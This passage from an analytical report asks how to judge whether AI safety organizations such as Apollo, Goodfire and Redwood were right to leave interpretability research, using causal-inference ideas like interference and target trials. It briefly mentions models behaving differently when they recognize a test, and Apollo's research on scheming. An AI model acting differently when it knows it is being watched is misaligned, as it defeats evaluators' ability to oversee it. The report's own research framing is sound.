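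In a hypothetical case, an organization can stay in interpretability or leave for work that is certain to be worth 4 points. If it stays, it will produce either a method worth 10 points or nothing of value. It should leave if the chance of producing the method is below 40%. An outsider thinks the evidence at the time was equally likely to have justified a 20% chance or a 60% chance.

If the method then succeeds, the outsider should be 75% confident that 60% was the right estimate, since 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. That leaves a 25% chance that leaving was the right decision. If the method fails, the outsider should be about 67% confident that 20% was right, since 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67. That leaves about a 33% chance that the organization should have stayed. A single outcome is therefore some evidence about the decision, but much less than it appears.

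Later successes also depended on things nobody had in 2022. Google DeepMind's team writes that before 2025, researchers had seen only minor cases of models behaving differently because they recognized a test. An organization that stayed could not have done the Sonnet 4.5 work before then.

Failure is just as hard to interpret. If autoencoders turn out to be a dead end, a group that left in 2022 may have avoided them, but it might not have chosen them had it stayed. It might have gone straight to probes, or kept working on parameter decomposition until that worked. The departures could also have contributed to the failure by leaving the field with fewer experienced researchers to find better methods.

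Predictions that people made before seeing the results are better evidence of their judgment. Google DeepMind's team expected autoencoder probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, tested this, and reported that it had been wrong. It learned of the mistake within about a year and changed its plans. An organization that avoided autoencoders for no particular reason would have a better record on this point without having judged the evidence any better.

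## Following people and teams, and designing a fairer comparison

By the time Apollo stopped doing interpretability, the three researchers who had led that work were doing it at Goodfire. A comparison of organizations counts this as one group leaving the field and another staying in it, even though the researchers had mainly changed employers.

### From Conjecture to Apollo to Goodfire

Lee Sharkey, who worked on interpretability at Conjecture before co-founding Apollo, is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, according to MATS. Dan Braun took the same route. He writes in *About me*, which predates his move to Goodfire, that he worked mostly on mechanistic interpretability at Conjecture and then became a founding member and lead engineer of Apollo. The June 2025 paper by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues lists both Bushnaq and Braun at Goodfire. In 2023 the two led Apollo's interpretability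 research with advice from Sharkey, according to the job advert *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*.

All three were still at Apollo when they published *Interpretability in Parameter Space* in January 2025, so they moved within about five months. The evaluations side lost fewer of its leaders. Jérémy Scheurer, one of two people leading that work in 2023, still appears in *About*, Apollo Research's staff list from July 2026, as does Marius Hobbhahn.

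Their work on parameter decomposition kept the same aim after the move. In the first method, from January 2025, each component took up as much memory as the whole network, so 100 components of a model with 67 million weights would have contained 6.7 billion numbers. The next method, from June 2025, divided each layer's weights into much smaller pieces. It also trained another network to predict which pieces were unnecessary for a given input, and checked the predictions by shrinking those pieces by random amounts.

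Random checks can miss some combinations, such as two pieces that cancel each other out, where removing either one alone changes the output but removing both does not. In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore searched for the removals that would damage the output most. They used this version on a language model with 67 million weights and could edit by hand the part that predicts emoticons. They also found that some misleading results in their 2025 paper had come from a technical choice in the earlier method. Another group could have found this too, but probably not as quickly. In a linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they describe the work as the latest in "our Parameter Decomposition agenda" and don't mention a break between employers.

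Two of these three companies left interpretability, but none of the three researchers did. A pivot can therefore move research elsewhere without ending it, though some research may still end. Six Apollo researchers co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025). By July 2026, only Alejandro Ortega of the six was still at Apollo, working on AI policy. Sharkey and Bushnaq are at Goodfire, and this report has no source for where the other three now work.

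Moving to another organization can also change whom the research serves. Apollo wanted its interpretability research to be independent of the leading AI companies, while Goodfire has investors and works inside OpenAI, so the same researchers may face different pressures at Goodfire. They have continued to release their code, so others can use the method whatever Goodfire does with it.

### When one group's choice changes another's results

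An ordinary comparison assumes that one organization's choice does not affect another's results. Statisticians call such effects interference. For example, if many people in a town get vaccinated, their unvaccinated neighbours are also less likely to fall ill, so comparing the two groups understates how much the vaccine helps.

Interference between a leaver and a stayer can be large if the stayer hires the leaver's team. Suppose one organization's interpretability team produces 6 points of useful research a year and its evaluations team produces 8, while a second organization produces 10 points of interpretability research. The first organization then closes its interpretability team and adds 3 points of evaluations work, while its former interpretability researchers produce 7 points at the second organization.

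| | First organization | Second organization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first keeps its team | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| The first leaves and the second hires the team | 11 | 17 | 28 |

Leaving lowered the first organization's score by only 3 points and raised the total by 4, but an observer who sees only the bottom row will find that the stayer scored 6 points more than the leaver. The second organization is a poor control because its 17 points include work by people who would otherwise have been at the first.

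An organization that stayed with interpretability can also influence another's decision to leave. If Goodfire's offers drew Apollo's researchers away, and Apollo dropped interpretability because nobody was left to lead it, then Goodfire's growth caused Apollo's pivot. The dates aren't enough to show whether this happened. The researchers had moved by June 2025, and the first sign that Apollo had stopped hiring for interpretability is from October.

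Ideas also move between organizations. In July 2024, Apollo's interpretability team published a list of more than 45 project ideas, which still appears in *Apollo Research (org)*, an index of forum posts. Anyone could use these ideas, so a stayer might have succeeded with one that a leaver published. Daniel Murfet, whose mathematics Timaeus builds on, commented on drafts of the 2026 paper on parameter decomposition, so even two stayers' results are not fully independent.

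Epidemiologists sometimes deal with interference by comparing whole towns instead of individuals. Here, that would mean comparing groups of organizations that exchange staff. But Conjecture's founders and early employees came mostly from EleutherAI, according to *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. The resulting group would run from EleutherAI through Conjecture and Apollo to Goodfire. It would contain both stayers and leavers, and there would be few other organizations to compare it with.

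### Who gets the credit

The three main papers on parameter decomposition illustrate a related problem. Goodfire published two and Apollo published one, but crediting each paper to the organization where the researchers did most of the work reverses the counts, because Bushnaq and Braun did most of the work for the June 2025 paper at Apollo. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* presents that method among the company's own research, which is normal when a new employer publishes a paper. This is misleading only if someone reads the company's list of research as a record of what staying in interpretability achieved.

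Dividing the credit by author doesn't solve the problem either. Four of the 2026 paper's eight authors worked at Goodfire, three were at MATS, and one, Linda Linsefors, was independent. An equal split would give Goodfire half the credit, even though its four employees are the only authors the paper marks as core contributors. But Linsefors contributed to the idea of searching for the most damaging removals, and a grant from Coefficient Giving supported her work. A funder who attributed the paper only to investors' money would overlook that grant.

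Redwood's 2022 "Mary" and "John" study, on a task called indirect object identification, is hard to assign to either group because Redwood did it as an interpretability organization and later became a leaver. Counting everything an organization has ever published would credit the leavers with a piece of interpretability research. Crediting the stayers instead would be no better, because none of them produced it.

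Suppose one organization publishes five good interpretability papers in two years, then leaves the field and publishes three good control papers in the next two. Another organization stays and publishes three good papers in each period. Over the four years, the leaver leads eight to six. If an observer sorts papers by subject and so credits the leaver's five interpretability papers to the stayer, the stayer leads 11 to three. Each organization has published three papers since the decision to leave or stay.

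How to treat Redwood's study depends on the question. It counts as interpretability research, no matter who did it, when the question is whether interpretability works. When the question is whether Redwood was wise to leave, the study is part of Redwood's situation before the decision, like its funding and staff. It may help predict how Redwood would have done by staying, but it can't be counted as a result of leaving.

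An observer can't tell from publication dates alone whether work was done before or after a decision, because papers often appear months after the research. The observer would need to ask when and where people did the work. Public remarks can help, as when Sharkey mentioned in an online discussion that Apollo was working on a method, which seems to have become parameter decomposition, but had nothing to share yet.

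### A trial that nobody will run

Epidemiologists often plan a study of existing records by first describing the randomized experiment they would run if they could, which they call the target trial. They then imitate every part of it except the random assignment. In this case, the experiment would take a group of interpretability organizations and toss a coin to decide which ones must leave. No funder will do that, but describing the experiment forces an observer to make several decisions before seeing who did well:

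1. Fix a start date and a rule for entry. The study might include every organization outside universities and large AI companies that had interpretability as a main agenda on 31 January 2025, judged only by what was known that day.
2. Define the choice. An organization might count as staying if at least a third of its researchers still work on interpretability a year later, and as leaving if fewer than a tenth do. Decide in advance what to do with those in between.
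3. Record whatever could affect both the choice and the results, as it stood on the start date. This includes funding, compute, the founders' experience, the leaders' AI timelines and their confidence in the field.
4. Follow every organization to the same end date, including any that close, merge or change their names. Follow the staff who leave, too.
5. Name the outcomes in advance, say how to measure them, and choose one as the most important.
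6. Compare organizations that were similar at the start. Then calculate how large an unrecorded difference between them would have to be to explain the result.

Suppose organizations have a year to choose whether to stay or pivot, and one closes after four months while still doing interpretability. It might have pivoted in the eighth month, so counting it only as a failed stayer would bring back a form of immortal time bias. One remedy is to enter two copies of every organization, one assigned to stay and one to pivot, and to stop following a copy once the real organization no longer fits its assignment. The closed organization fit both assignments until it closed, so its closure counts as a failure in both groups.

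Dropping copies can introduce a new selection bias, because organizations that change course may already be struggling. Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to similar organizations that they are still following. The correction needs enough similar organizations, which this field may not have.

Whether Apollo counts as a stayer depends on how a study defines the choice. At the end of January 2025, Apollo had just said it wanted a larger interpretability team, so a study that sorted organizations by their plans would count it as a stayer. A study that sorted them by what they did over the following year would probably count it as a leaver. Sorting by plans measures the effect of deciding to stay, even for organizations that later leave. To measure the effect of actually staying, a study can sort by conduct instead, but this is more open to bias because events during the year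 also influence what an organization does.

Outcomes chosen after the results are known could favour either side. In September 2026 Apollo Research published an account of Hobbhahn's testimony to the US Senate on scheming. An observer who then decided to measure influence on legislators would favour Apollo. An observer who had just read the 2026 paper on parameter decomposition might decide to measure advances in understanding neural networks, which would favour Goodfire.

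### The organizations on the January 2025 paper

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* provides a ready-made list for trying this design. Its 29 authors came from 19 institutions, seven of them universities. The table tracks the other 12.

| Organization | Work in January 2025 | Latest known position | Eligible for the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Interpretability, evaluations and governance | Scheming research, monitoring and governance in 2026; no interpretability team | Yes |
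| Goodfire | Interpretability | Interpretability in 2026 | Yes |
| Timaeus | Interpretability | Unsourced after January 2025 | Yes |
| Decode Research | Interpretability tools | Unsourced | Yes |
| Leap Labs | Interpretability, by its 2023 plan | Unsourced | Yes, if still active at the start |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | Interpretability | Unsourced | Yes |
| EleutherAI | Open models and interpretability | Unsourced | Doubtful |
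| FAR.AI | Several programmes, including interpretability | Unsourced | Doubtful |
| METR | Evaluations | Evaluations in 2026 | No |
| MATS | Training researchers | Three authors on the 2026 paper from Goodfire | No |
| Google DeepMind | AI development, with an interpretability team | Pragmatic interpretability in December 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | AI development, with an interpretability team | Used interpretability to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 | No |

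METR is on the list because one of its staff, William Saunders, was an author. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anyone who assumed that every organization on the list did interpretability in 2025 would count METR as having left the field, though it was already an evaluator.

Of the eight organizations that are or might be eligible, only Apollo and Goodfire have a sourced position for late 2026, so the share still doing interpretability could be anywhere from one in eight to seven in eight. Excluding the two whose eligibility is uncertain narrows the range only to between one in six and five in six. Reporting the share as one in two, based only on Apollo and Goodfire, would be a mistake because organizations that publish regular news are easier to trace and may also be doing better.

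An observer can follow only two organizations in the cohort, one that left interpretability and one that stayed. Because they share a team, there is strong interference between them. Tracing the other six might take only a few emails to their founders and would add more than any statistical adjustment to these two.

The list is itself a selected sample. Apollo prepared the review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and supplied six of the authors. The organizers presumably had to know the other authors and get them to agree, and people who agree to write about a field's open problems probably think those problems are worth solving. Redwood and Conjecture are missing because they had already left the field, so the cohort can't be used to judge whether they were right to leave. Transluce, which had launched three months earlier, is also missing. Any group that closed before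 2025 would be missing too, so the cohort would include only groups that survived.

Affiliations on a paper go out of date. The journal version of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in September 2025, lists Sharkey and Bushnaq at Apollo, although they had moved by June. A comparison starting in September would count Apollo as having an interpretability team whose leaders had already left. The cohort should start in January, with each author's employer checked separately.

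### Other designs

An observer could instead compare the same team before and after a pivot, which keeps many of its people and habits constant. The parameter decomposition team went from toy models at Apollo to a language model at Goodfire. The move may have helped, but so may the five new co-authors the team had by 2026 and the lessons from two earlier versions of its method. To separate these causes, an observer would need several years of records from before the move and a similar team that stayed where it was.

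This design can mislead when a team pivots after a bad year. Suppose luck makes a team's yearly output vary around 5 points, and the team changes direction after a year when it produced 2. Its next year will probably be better whatever it does. Results from several years before the pivot would show whether the bad year was unusual or part of a long decline.

Matched pairs compare each leaver with a stayer that looked similar when the leaver made its decision. Apollo and Timaeus are close in age but had very different amounts of money, and Redwood has no obvious match. Even rough matching quickly becomes impossible, because four yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether an organization is a company and whether it has a year's funding, produce 16 types, and eight organizations could fill at most half of them. Matching also needs private information, because two groups that look alike from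 outside may have had very different opinions of their own results.

Funders' records are more promising for estimating what another grant would add. Funders know who applied, what each applicant planned and, in some cases, how reviewers scored the plans. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant probably resemble those who narrowly received one, so later differences between them are some evidence of the money's effect. The researcher would need the funders' permission, the full list of applications and a way to find out what happened to unsuccessful applicants.

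One public example of such an application is Apollo Research's 2023 request for money to hire three people, one for evaluations, one for interpretability and one to work across both, at $150,000 to $250,000 each. Apollo therefore estimated the same cost range for an interpretability researcher as for an evaluator. Open Philanthropy also recorded why it supported Apollo before anyone knew the results. Records like these are rarely public for unsuccessful applicants.

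This design would not show whether an organization should leave interpretability, because a grant decision and a pivot are different events. Some rejected applicants will also find money elsewhere, which makes the two groups more alike. A funder could get better evidence by drawing lots among borderline applications that it finds equally good. This would be a small randomized experiment, and the funder would give up little if its reviewers truly can't tell which applications are better.

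Experts could also rate research without knowing who produced it. They would need a random sample of each organization's work, including failures, since a list of favourite papers would show each one's best results rather than its typical ones. Removing names may not be enough, because anyone who follows the field would recognize parameter decomposition and know who works on it, so raters should say when they recognize whose work they are rating.

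Expert rating also works poorly for confidential research. METR's assessment drew on information that AI companies don't publish, and some of Apollo's evaluations may be equally hard for an outsider to judge. Raters who saw only public work would underrate organizations that do much of their work in private, which are more often evaluators than interpretability groups. Raters would also have to compare a test that changed one company's decision this year with a method that might detect deception in five years. Their disagreements would reflect their AI timelines as much as the quality of the work.

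### What so few cases can establish

No design can reliably estimate the average effect of leaving interpretability from eight or fewer organizations, and the target trial mostly shows how much is missing. That is a fair objection to doing all this planning, but some useful claims don't concern averages.

A single case can disprove a general claim. The three researchers who continued their interpretability work at Goodfire are a counterexample to the claim that such research stops when an organization gives it up. A well-documented case can also rule out a particular cause. Redwood's 2022 grant, for example, rules out lack of money as the organization's reason for leaving interpretability.

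Evidence about why one organization changed course can be strong even if no other organization resembles it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Apollo left interpretability because of customer demand or because of disappointing results. He then finds the kind of planning document that would be four times as likely to exist if demand was the reason. The probability that demand was the reason rises from 50% to 80%, however many other organizations he has studied. Because this result depends on the estimate of four times, he should justify that estimate and, ideally, write it down before opening the files.

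Comparing a few cases closely can also show where two explanations predict different events. For example, dated emails or interviews could settle whether Apollo's researchers left before or after its leaders decided to end the work, without a larger sample.

Organizations that face this choice next could make such evidence much easier to collect. Before deciding, their leaders could write down their reasons, their AI timelines, the result that would change their minds, and what they expect to happen if they stay. They could give the document to a funder and agree to publish it two years later, whether or not the decision worked out.
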